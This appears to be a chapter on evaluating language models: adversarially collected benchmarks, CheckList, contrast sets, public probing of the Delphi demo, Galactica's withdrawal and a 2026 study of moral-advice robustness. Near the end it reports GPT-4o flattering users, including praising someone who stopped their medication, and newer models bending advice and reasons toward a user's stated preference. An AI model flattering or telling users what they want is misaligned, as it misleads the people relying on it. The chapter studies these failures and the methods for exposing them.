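The programs did much worse. The accuracy of a second neural network that no writer had targeted fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on questions written against the retrieval program. The best Quizbowl system of the time had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions in 2017, but it lost 300–30 to a comparable team on 40 of the new questions. The writers had not targeted that system either, although it contained a retrieval component.

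The effect worked in only one direction. Questions written against the neural network hardly affected the retrieval program, so some of the weaknesses the writers found were specific to the program they targeted. Some of the difficulty also had little to do with language. In a sample of 100 questions, 38% reworded clues from the programs' training data and 25% needed several steps of reasoning, but 26% used new clues, and a program may fail on these only because it lacks the fact.

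### Adversarial NLI

Quizbowl writers are rare and skilled. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) showed that ordinary online workers could also fool good models often enough to fill a large dataset.

Each worker got a passage and a label, and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. After each try, the worker saw the probability the model gave to each label. The job ended when the model made a mistake or the worker ran out of tries. Two other people then checked each hypothesis that had fooled the model, and a third settled any disagreement. Workers earned a bonus for each hypothesis that passed this check.

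One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

The researchers ran three rounds. After each one, they trained a stronger model on the new examples as well as the old ones and gave it to the workers to attack:

| Round | Model | Passages | Verified error rate | Average tries |
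|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with more training data | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 8.6% | 6.4 |

The verified error rate is the share of the workers' hypotheses that the model got wrong and that passed the check. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.9% in the third round.

The test set for each round contains only verified model mistakes. The BERT model from round 1 therefore scored 0% on the round 1 test set, although it scored 86.7% on MultiNLI. For rounds 2 and 3, the researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each try, so one copy could still correctly answer an item that another copy got wrong. The RoBERTa models from those rounds scored 19.3% and 20.4% on their own test sets, below the 33% expected from guessing.

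### Dynabench

Nie and colleagues hoped to repeat the process indefinitely. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, built a website for doing so. Visitors or paid workers typed an example, saw the model's answer straight away and could inspect which words had influenced it. Other people checked the successful examples, and the organisers replaced the model between rounds. The site opened with four tasks:

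| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Kiela and colleagues took these rates as a clear sign that language processing was "far from solved". But the rates don't describe ordinary use, because people were trying to cause mistakes, and the tasks used different models and interfaces. The three rounds of Adversarial NLI supply more than 99% of the inference examples, yet Nie and colleagues reported an overall verified error rate of 9.5% for those rounds, so the two groups must have counted different things.

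In the sentiment project, some workers wrote sentences from scratch and others edited sentences from real reviews. Editing worked better because the results were more varied. Writing examples that models get wrong is expensive. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI.

### CheckList: testing one ability at a time

People who are free to attack a model in any way tend to return to the tricks that work, and they may never try some basic things. CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrows a remedy from software engineering. The tester draws up a table with a row for each ability, such as handling negation, names, typos or the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

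- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. A sentiment model should not label "The food is not poor" as negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer. If a tweet to an airline mentions Cuba, changing it to Canada should leave the sentiment alone.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

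Invariance and directional tests only compare two of the model's answers, so nobody has to label the original text. For the simple sentences, the tester writes a template with gaps for, say, a negation, a verb and a noun, and software fills the gaps with every combination of words from a list.

In November 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. These are some of the failure rates, in percent:

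| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Invariance: change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

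The two research models, whose training data had no "neutral" answers, did better than the commercial ones on almost every test that didn't require one. This was surprising because the companies regularly tested their services and received fault reports from customers.

A BERT model with an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD failed simple reading questions. When it was given the facts that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor and asked who is not an actor, it answered "Mark", and it got every question of this kind wrong. When the passage said that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, the model named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. With the sexes reversed, it wrongly named the woman only 3.2% of the time.

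A failure rate of 100% on one template shows that a model can't handle one kind of sentence, but the model can still be right about most sentences with negation. The BERT sentiment model correctly classified 91.5% of the ordinary film-review sentences containing a negation. Ribeiro and colleagues also chose to publish tests with high failure rates, so an average of the published figures would be a poor estimate of how often the models fail.

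The method also helped other testers. Microsoft's sentiment team spent about five hours with it and found many faults they hadn't known about in a product they already tested heavily. In a separate experiment, 18 people had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 significant bugs, those with a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had the templates found 6.2. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the list, since the difference between the last two figures is small and, with six people in each group, could easily be chance.

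### Contrast sets: every item must be right

Contrast sets are built from a benchmark's own items, unlike CheckList's simple sentences, which don't look much like benchmark items. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts, usually the people who had built a dataset, to make small edits to items from its test set. Most of these edits change the correct answer. A model passes only if it answers the original item and all its edited versions correctly.

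One of their groups comes from a task in which a model sees a pair of pictures and judges whether a sentence about them is true. One picture shows two chow dogs of similar colour, face to face. Suppose a model checks the kind of animal and the number but ignores colour. On slightly shortened versions of the sentences, it would give these answers:

| Sentence | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
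| Two similarly coloured dogs are face to face. | True | True |
| Two similarly coloured cats are face to face. | False | False |
| Three similarly coloured dogs are face to face. | False | False |
| Two differently coloured dogs are face to face. | False | True |

The model's accuracy on these items is 75%, but it fails the group, because the last answer shows that it ignored the colours. The measure over a whole test, called contrast consistency, is

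$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{groups with every item right}}{\text{all groups}}$$

Someone who guesses true or false at random has an accuracy of 50% but passes a group of four only 1 time in 16.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. The leading or nearly leading models scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. On the picture task, a model's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and its consistency was 30.1%. The last figure sounds dreadful, but much of it is arithmetic. A group in that set has about two edited items on average, plus the original. If a model's mistakes were scattered at random, it would pass about

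$$0.764 \times 0.611^2 \approx 0.29$$

of the groups, or 29%. The consistency score is a stricter way of counting the same mistakes, so it shouldn't be set beside an ordinary accuracy score as if the difference were a further loss.

The edited items were not much harder for people. On four of the datasets, the researchers tested colleagues who had not written the edits, and these colleagues scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. A model's success on the edited items is still only weak evidence that it would handle others, because the experts could write only a few of the possible edits.

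Gardner and colleagues deliberately used no model to choose the edits, because editors who see a model's answers start to target that model's quirks.

### Bowman's argument against the scores

Adversarial NLI and parts of Dynabench do the opposite and keep only what a particular model got wrong. Samuel Bowman, who led the work on SNLI, thinks this makes the resulting scores useless as a measure of ability. The argument, from Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, goes like this:

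1. An adversarially collected test set consists of items that a chosen model got wrong.
2. If a model makes any mistakes at all, on any possible input, someone could collect those mistakes into a test set.
3. The model would score 0% on that set. So would a model that fails on one input in three, and so would one that fails on one in a million. A very similar model would also do badly, however able it was.
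4. People often disagree about the right label for an inference item, and many of these disagreements are matters of judgement. Even a careful, well-qualified person will therefore sometimes differ from the majority, and the scoring will count this as a mistake.
5. Someone could collect those items too, and the careful person would score 0%.
6. A method that can give a competent person 0% does not measure competence. The absolute scores are therefore "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

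The argument is sound for the target model. BERT would have scored 0% on the first round of Adversarial NLI even if it had been twice as good. For a model unlike the target, "meaningless" is a little strong. If such a model scores 90% on the set, it can evidently handle many things that the target could not. But a score of 40% doesn't mean that the model gets inference wrong 60% of the time in general.

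Nie and colleagues discarded items when the checkers sided against the writer, but an item could still pass with one dissenter, so the checking doesn't rule out the fourth premise. For example, one passage defines melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The writer's hypothesis was that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The writer and two checkers called this a contradiction, while a third checker called it neutral. The third checker would get this item wrong, and would score 0% on a test made only of items where they dissented in this way.

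In a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman recommended a slower method in which researchers decide which features of language matter, hire careful workers to collect a representative sample, and check it thoroughly. He accepted adversarial collection as a way to analyse models, get training data and compare the robustness of a known group of models, but rejected it for benchmarks, including ones meant only to rank models.

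### Does the choice of target change the ranking?

His objection to rankings rests on a study he worked on, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which used a program called AFLite to select hard items from four existing datasets. AFLite takes one model's internal representation of each item, trains many simple classifiers on these representations, and discards the items that most of the classifiers get right. The researchers ran AFLite with each of 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 on every selection.

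Stronger targets produced harder tests. When the target was the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45% on the remaining MultiNLI items, although most had scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. The target also affected how the models ranked. Nearly every model ranked several places lower on items selected against the same pretrained model, and none ranked higher.

Some of this reshuffling is noise, since a few lucky answers can change the order when every model scores between 35% and 45%. But noise would move a model up as often as down, so it can't explain why each model did so badly on items selected against it. Selecting against a stronger model also left a larger share of items on which human judges had disagreed.

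This evidence comes mainly from a filtering program. Phang and colleagues had only a few human-written sets to examine and drew no firm conclusion about them. The results of Nie and colleagues do point the same way, though. They trained three models on all the data from the three rounds and some older datasets, with these scores:

| Model | MultiNLI | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
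|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | 89.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

RoBERTa was the best of the three on MultiNLI and on the items written against BERT. On the items written against RoBERTa, it scored below XLNet and barely above BERT. Someone who saw only the last two columns would conclude that BERT and RoBERTa were about equally good.

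### The case for repeated rounds

Kiela and colleagues had anticipated much of this criticism. They argued that a model's worst-case performance matters more than its average if it will be dealing with people in an important system. They proposed attacking a mixture of models with different designs so that a test wouldn't depend too heavily on one target, and the fourth inference round on Dynabench used two models. They conceded that no mixture can represent models that don't exist yet. They also recommended testing each new model on every past round and on good ordinary test sets, rather than relying on one adversarial score.

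A mixture of targets makes comparisons fairer, but the score still doesn't measure ability, because the test leaves out everything the targets got right. Repeated rounds give better evidence, because the error rate during collection counts failed attempts to fool the model as well as successful ones, which avoids Bowman's objection. When that rate falls from 18.3% to 8.1%, the model has become harder to fool, provided that the workers are equally skilled and the passages equally difficult, as Nie and colleagues note. This is hard to guarantee, since workers get better with practice and the researchers raised the pay and the number of tries as the rounds went on.

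Phang and colleagues didn't reject the method either, but they advised testing a wide range of models and never using the target model to judge how hard a test is.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The same problem affects *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known recent benchmarks. It collected very difficult academic questions because models were getting nearly everything right on older tests. According to Scale Labs, almost 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

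Leading models of the time tried every question first. A question went on to human reviewers only if the models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse than random guessing. The public set has 2,500 questions.

In its summary of *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale AI cited the leading models' low scores as evidence of "a significant gap" between them and human experts. There probably was a gap in early 2025, but these scores couldn't measure it, because the screening made low scores certain for the models used in it and likely for closely related models. The comparison with experts is also uneven. Each question's author knew the answer to that question, but a single expert, such as a hummingbird anatomist, would presumably fail most of the mathematics.

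Screening of this kind can also raise the share of faulty questions in a test. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the screening keeps the question. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and the models fail all of these but only 10% of the other 950. The screening keeps 50 faulty questions and 95 sound ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 34%.

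Expert reviewers should then catch some of the faulty questions, but they evidently missed many. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The benchmark's team partly confirmed this and began revising the questions.

On 22 September 2026 the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. None of these models existed during the original screening, so their scores are better suited to comparison than those of the models used to select the questions. The scores still don't measure what share of expert knowledge a model has, because the exam excluded questions that models could already answer in 2024.

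## What happens when the public probes a demo?

On 14 October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, which had built the AllenNLP demos, put a model called Delphi online. Visitors typed in an action, such as ignoring a phone call from a friend, and Delphi answered with a moral judgement, such as "it's rude". Delphi received millions of queries within weeks, many from people trying to get a terrible answer. Unlike the writers on Dynabench, these visitors had no instructions, and nobody checked their examples.

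### How Delphi learned its judgements

The institute released Delphi with a paper, *Delphi* (2021). The revised July 2022 version of *Can machines learn morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes the model in more detail. The researchers started with an 11-billion-parameter language model that had already had extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million examples of moral judgements.

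The examples came from five existing datasets. For the largest, online workers read situations from an advice column, short stories and two Reddit forums, then wrote rules of thumb, such as that it's rude to run the blender at 5am. Programs turned each rule into several examples, including questions and negated statements with the answer reversed. This dataset supplied about 1.45 million of the 1.7 million examples but has only 292,000 rules, so there are far fewer separate human opinions than examples.

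The original paper reported that Delphi was 92.1% accurate at judging described situations but only 77.8% accurate at choosing the more acceptable of two actions. The revised paper's headline figure, 92.8%, averages 91.2% on described situations and 94.3% on yes-or-no statements. To get these figures, the researchers took 1,000 held-out examples of each kind and asked three online workers whether Delphi's answer was plausible, with the majority deciding. This marking was lenient. When a program checked whether Delphi had picked the right label out of "good", "bad" and "up to the individual", the model's accuracy on described situations was 80.4%.

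GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that Delphi's accuracy fell from 92.1% in the lab to "a little over 80%" in public use. It didn't say who measured the second figure, which queries they used or how they marked the answers, and the main text of the revised paper gives no accuracy for public queries. Without those details, readers can't attribute the drop to harder questions from the public, because stricter marking alone produces a drop almost as large on the lab's own test.

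### What visitors found

Visitors soon noticed that small changes in wording could reverse a judgement. GeekWire and the magazine Nautilus published some of these cases, and Jiang and colleagues added others in their revised paper:

| Input | Answer | Changed input | Answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide | Wrong | Genocide, "if it makes everybody happy" | Okay | GeekWire |
| Practising drums at 12:15pm | Okay | Practising drums at 12:30pm | Rude | Jiang and colleagues |
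| Torturing a cat in secret | Cruel | Torturing a cat if others don't see it | Okay | Jiang and colleagues |
| Telling a Christian that God does not exist | Okay | Telling a Muslim that God does not exist | Wrong | Nautilus |

The revised paper suggests that mistakes like the first one arose because phrases that usually accompany good actions could flip Delphi's judgement of a bad one. A single word could also make Delphi condemn a good action. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, two philosophers writing for the Carnegie Council, mention that it condemned violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children. They also found that Delphi's judgements sometimes barely changed when they should have. It called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children "reasonable" and spending $15 million "okay".

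Other answers were biased. According to Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021), Delphi judged a black man walking towards you at night less favourably than a white man. Dazed's *An 'ethical' AI trained on human morals has turned racist* reported that Delphi labelled Britain and the United States "good" but Nigeria, Mexico and Iraq "dangerous". The country labels are weaker evidence of bias, because "dangerous" could be travel advice and Delphi's training data mixed practical warnings with moral judgements. The different answers about the two men can't be explained this way, since only the man's race had changed.

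### How the institute responded

Within days the institute added a disclaimer. One version, quoted in a Verge report archived by the AI Incident Database, presented the demo as a way to study "the promises and limitations of machine ethics". The institute soon required visitors to tick three boxes accepting terms and conditions before asking anything. It also removed the feature that compared two actions. The revised paper says such comparisons were not Delphi's intended use.

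Meanwhile the researchers added filters against racist and sexist answers, and the demo moved from version 1.0 to 1.0.4. The potato judgement disappeared, and Dazed found that Delphi now labelled genocide wrong even if it made everybody happy. But the revised paper reports that Delphi still approved of genocide "if it creates jobs", so correcting a famous example had evidently not removed the underlying fault. GeekWire reported that the institute was changing how it reviewed programs before releasing them to the public.

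The researchers also used the public's queries as training data. They selected 78,131 queries, favouring frequent ones and those about gender, race, religion and other identities. At least three workers saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. When the workers disagreed, the researchers kept all their answers. They added the results to the Norm Bank and trained a new model, Delphi+, which the demo was using by the time of the revised paper.

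To see whether this had reduced bias, they combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, making about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted an error whenever the model disagreed with a statement. The error rate fell from 1.30% for the original Delphi to 0.68% for Delphi+, or from roughly 105 statements to 55. Most of the errors concerned poor people or people from particular countries. Some may not reflect prejudice, because "have the right" can be read as a claim about how the world is. When the statements used "should have the right" instead, the original Delphi disagreed with only 0.19% of them, and Delphi+ with 0.14%.

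This is reasonable evidence that the retraining helped with statements about rights. To measure how much better Delphi+ was at answering what visitors had asked, the researchers would have needed to set aside some public queries and compare both models on them. The original Delphi made no errors on the statements about gender, although users had received sexist answers from the demo, so the test evidently missed some kinds of bias.

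The workers' corrections also protected Delphi+ from learning directly from people who wanted it to fail. Meta needed another solution when it trained a chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, on the public's conversations and feedback. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) studied methods for learning from helpful users while ignoring those trying to trick the model. They also released the conversations, with identifying details removed, so other researchers could use them.

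### What screenshots leave out

A genuine screenshot can prove that a model gave a particular answer, and two screenshots whose prompts differ by one word can show that the word mattered. Even a large collection of screenshots can't show how often the model fails, because people rarely post the ordinary answers they also got.

Delphi received about three million different queries in its first few weeks. Even if it had answered 99.9% of them well, it would have given about 3,000 bad answers. At 80%, it would have given about 600,000. Someone who saw twenty appalling answers on social media could not tell which rate was closer to the truth.

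The institute could have estimated the rate by having people mark the answers to a random sample of queries from its records. Like the error rates on Dynabench, that estimate wouldn't have described ordinary use. To measure ordinary use, somebody would have had to collect everyday moral questions separately.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi more systematically. To find out which moral principles it had picked up, they gave it three questionnaires that psychologists use on people. Delphi couldn't answer on a seven-point scale, so they rewrote the statements as sets of prompts. For one questionnaire, they turned each of 44 statements into ten prompts, such as that a socially acceptable action can never be wrong, or that it can never be right, and counted how many answers supported the principle.

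Delphi's answers gave the most weight to personal rights, care and fairness, and less to community and loyalty. Fraser and colleagues had expected roughly this from the young, English-speaking North Americans who probably supplied much of the training data. Delphi also agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, but with none that allowed harm for a greater good, such as torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb.

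The questionnaire result suggests that Delphi hadn't learned a crude utilitarianism, in which enough happiness justifies anything, even though the most famous screenshot shows it approving of genocide "if it makes everybody happy". This makes the revised paper's explanation more likely, that the cheerful phrase swayed Delphi's answer. The comparison isn't perfect, because the questionnaire was short and the institute had already updated the demo.

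In early trials of the questionnaires, Delphi agreed with all the statements in one section and rejected almost all their direct negations, which made every principle look equally important. Fraser and colleagues had to add milder opposites, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history", to find any differences between the principles. The scores don't measure a failure rate, because the researchers didn't treat any moral view as correct. The questionnaires' advantage over a collection of screenshots is that the researchers chose the prompts in advance and counted all the answers.

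### Is the task itself a mistake?

Most of the public criticism concerned particular answers. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argued that better answers wouldn't help, and that any model of this kind should be considered "unsafe at any accuracy". They had several reasons:

- A few words of text can't stand in for a situation. The facts that matter may be missing, and people sometimes choose differently when they face a dilemma in virtual reality instead of reading about it.
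- The training data mix morality with other things. Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly unethical.
- The institute called Delphi descriptive, meaning that it reported what people believe. But an answer such as "it's wrong" tells the reader what to do, whatever its makers intended.
- Averaging people's opinions doesn't produce an ethical system. Societies work out their ethics through argument, and today's majority may be wrong.
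- Nobody can hold a model responsible for its judgements.

In the revised paper, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their moral views since 1981. The survey reports common opinions without endorsing them, and they argued that Delphi's output could be read the same way. They said nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority or a source of advice. They also rejected the claim that conflicting opinions make a poor starting point. Philosophers routinely start with intuitions that contradict one another and revise them until they fit together, a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

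The second reply is good, though the paper concedes that Delphi doesn't resolve contradictions in this way. The comparison with a survey is less convincing. A survey might report that 60% of people disapprove of something, so readers know that 40% don't. Delphi returned a single verdict, and even a reader who knew that it was only predicting opinion couldn't tell whether the opinion was nearly unanimous.

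Allen and Karlan objected that the original paper had dismissed ethical theory and ignored two decades of work on why neither rules nor examples are enough alone. The revised paper says that a good system would need both. In 2025 Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published a further version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It includes two experiments that combine rules with examples. It also describes Delphi more narrowly, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants, and acknowledges that most of them were white and educated.

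The 2025 paper also compares Delphi's 92.8% with GPT-4's 79.5%, and concludes that general training doesn't fully teach a model to predict people's moral judgements. Delphi had a large advantage because it was trained on more than a million examples from the same source as the test, while GPT-4's prompt included none. The result is weak evidence of which model would give better advice.

The two sides later moved closer together. Jiang and Talat (2023) reviewed the dispute and the work that followed in a joint talk, *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality*. Jiang gave the example of lying to protect a friend's feelings. If one person calls this good and another calls it bad, the average is neutral, the same as for wearing a blue shirt. A newer model, Kaleido, avoids this by listing the values at stake and whether each supports or opposes the action. For the lie, well-being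 supports it and honesty opposes it. The researchers built Kaleido's training data from about 30,000 user-submitted situations, with GPT-4 writing the values. They say Kaleido's purpose is not to output a judgement, which addresses one of the critics' main objections.

### Two faster retreats

On 15 November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works, and invited people to use it to summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Users quickly got it to produce fluent nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it on subjects he knew and found its answers wrong or biased but authoritative in tone, which he considered dangerous. Meta withdrew the demo after three days.

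Galactica's makers had warned on the site that its output could be unreliable, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people had been casually misusing it. His complaint was reasonable about the users who had asked for an absurd article about bears in space, but it was a poor response to Black, who had used the demo for what Meta was advertising. A false summary of a real subject is also harder to spot than an absurd article, and a general warning doesn't help a reader find the false sentence.

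Meta left Galactica's weights available for download, so researchers could still rerun a reported failure after the demo went offline. Delphi's demo stayed up, but Fraser and colleagues noted that the public could reach the model only through it, and each update made earlier answers harder to reproduce.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. Users began posting examples of extravagant flattery. ChatGPT had praised a deliberately ridiculous business idea and congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days after releasing it.

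In this case OpenAI confirmed that the screenshots reflected a general problem. It explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. It promised to add such tests and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a release.

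### Moral judgements in 2026

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models' moral judgements stay the same after changes that shouldn't matter. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, though later models have since overtaken all four. They started with 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices that an AI agent might face. Each had one reason for an action, one reason against it and no obvious right answer.

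A program playing the user asked for advice and presented the two reasons, either together or in separate messages, and in either order. In some conversations the user first stated a preference. In others the user mentioned the weather or a new fact relevant to the decision. These combinations produced 48,000 conversations across the four models. Another language model rated the final advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). In a sample, its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time. The researchers checked only whether the advice changed when it shouldn't have, not whether it was right.

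Talk of the weather had no effect on any model. All four generally changed their advice in response to relevant new facts, though Claude barely moved when a new fact favoured the action in the dilemmas about AI agents. The other results were less good:

- Reversing the order of the two reasons switched the advice from "do it" to "don't", or the other way round, in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The models tended to favour the reason they had heard last, and this effect was significant only when the reasons came in separate messages.
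- Splitting the reasons across messages, instead of giving them together, switched the advice in 10% to 24% of cases.
- When the user stated a preference, GPT and the two Gemini models moved towards it by 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average. Claude showed no significant shift.

No model passed every criterion. Tennant and colleagues were especially concerned about the third result, because the models also adjusted their reasons to suit the user. A person checking a decision may then get a persuasive argument for what they already planned to do.

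The researchers chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, so a small shift could be enough to switch a model's advice from a hesitant "yes" to a hesitant "no". Some of the switches may be noise, because models accessed through an interface can give different answers to the same input, and cost kept the researchers from repeating the experiment with more random settings. But noise wouldn't consistently favour the last reason, so the effect of order is real even if its exact size is uncertain.

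## How large was the gap, and did better models close it?

In 2020 researchers tested published SQuAD models on questions about Amazon product reviews. BERT-Large scored 80.8, 11.9 points below its SQuAD score, and AllenNLP's version of BiDAF scored 56.2, a drop of 21.0 points. BERT lost fewer points, but it also had a much higher SQuAD score, and models with higher SQuAD scores nearly always do better on other questions too. To judge whether BERT is unusually robust, we need to know how a typical model with the same SQuAD score does on the reviews.

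### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to test whether better models close the gap. They illustrated the problem with two imaginary models. One falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on new data, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the new data, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first.

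Their solution is to test many ordinary models on both sets of data and fit a line that predicts the new score from the standard one. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f))$$

Here *β*(*x*) is the score on the new data that the line predicts for a model with a standard score of *x*. An ordinary model has an effective robustness of about zero, even if its score drops a lot on the new data.

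The Amazon scores show how this works. For simplicity, draw the line through just two models, BiDAF (77.2 on SQuAD, 56.2 on Amazon) and BERT-Large (92.7 and 80.8). Its slope is (80.8 − 56.2) / (92.7 − 77.2), or 1.587, so

$$\beta(x) = 56.2 + 1.587 \times (x - 77.2)$$

| | SQuAD | Amazon | Drop | Predicted Amazon score | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenga | 82.8 | 64.1 | 18.7 | 65.1 | −1.0 |
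| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 70.0 | −0.8 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 84.6 | −2.9 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 84.3 | +1.4 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 | 84.6 | +7.5 |

Jenga and the ELMo model fall close to the line, although it was drawn without them. The drop shrinks steadily as SQuAD scores rise, so BERT's smaller drop is about what we would expect from its SQuAD score. People are far above the line. A proper fit to all the models gives somewhat different values.

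Researchers usually rescale the accuracies before fitting the line, so that a gain of two percentage points counts for more near 100% than near 50%. Going from 95% to 97% removes 40% of a model's errors, while going from 50% to 52% removes only 4%. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) found that the line fits best after converting each accuracy *α* to its logit, log(*α*/(1 − *α*)).

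A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues tested image classifiers trained to resist tiny changes to pixels. On one test made from video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the training made models of one common design 8.5 points less accurate on that test. They therefore recommend checking that a method raises accuracy on the new data as well as effective robustness.

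The measure also works only if a straight line fits the models' scores, and *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that some distribution shifts don't produce one. Adversarially collected test sets are a clear example. On a set of images that the model ResNet-50 had got wrong, Taori and colleagues found that weaker models scored close to chance while scores rose steeply among stronger models, so a single straight line through those results would mean little.

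### The same questions about different text

The Amazon scores come from *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, by Miller, Krauth and colleagues. They applied the process that had produced SQuAD to four sources of text: other Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the length of the passages to SQuAD's and gave paid workers nearly the same instructions. They then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard, each with the same settings as in its original submission.

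For comparison, some of the researchers practised on 500 SQuAD questions and then answered about 1,000 from each test set. The table gives the average fall in F1 from the original SQuAD:

| Source of the new questions | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

People's scores fell about as much on the new Wikipedia questions as on the Amazon ones, so the change of source had almost no effect on them, but it lowered the models' scores by about 16 points.

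The Wikipedia result is also evidence about whether repeated testing had inflated SQuAD scores. By 2020 developers had been submitting models to the same test for almost four years. They couldn't see the questions, but they could keep whatever changes happened to raise the score. After enough attempts, a model may suit those particular questions better than others of the same kind, a problem known as adaptive overfitting. If this had happened, the newest models should have scored little better than older ones on fresh questions.

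Miller and colleagues found no sign that models had overfitted to the old test. Each extra point on the old test came with 0.92 points on the new one, and the relationship was almost perfectly linear. XLNet, the best model on the old test, was also the best on the new one. It scored 2.7 points lower on the new test, but so did people, who had not been trained or selected using the old test, so the new questions were probably just slightly harder.

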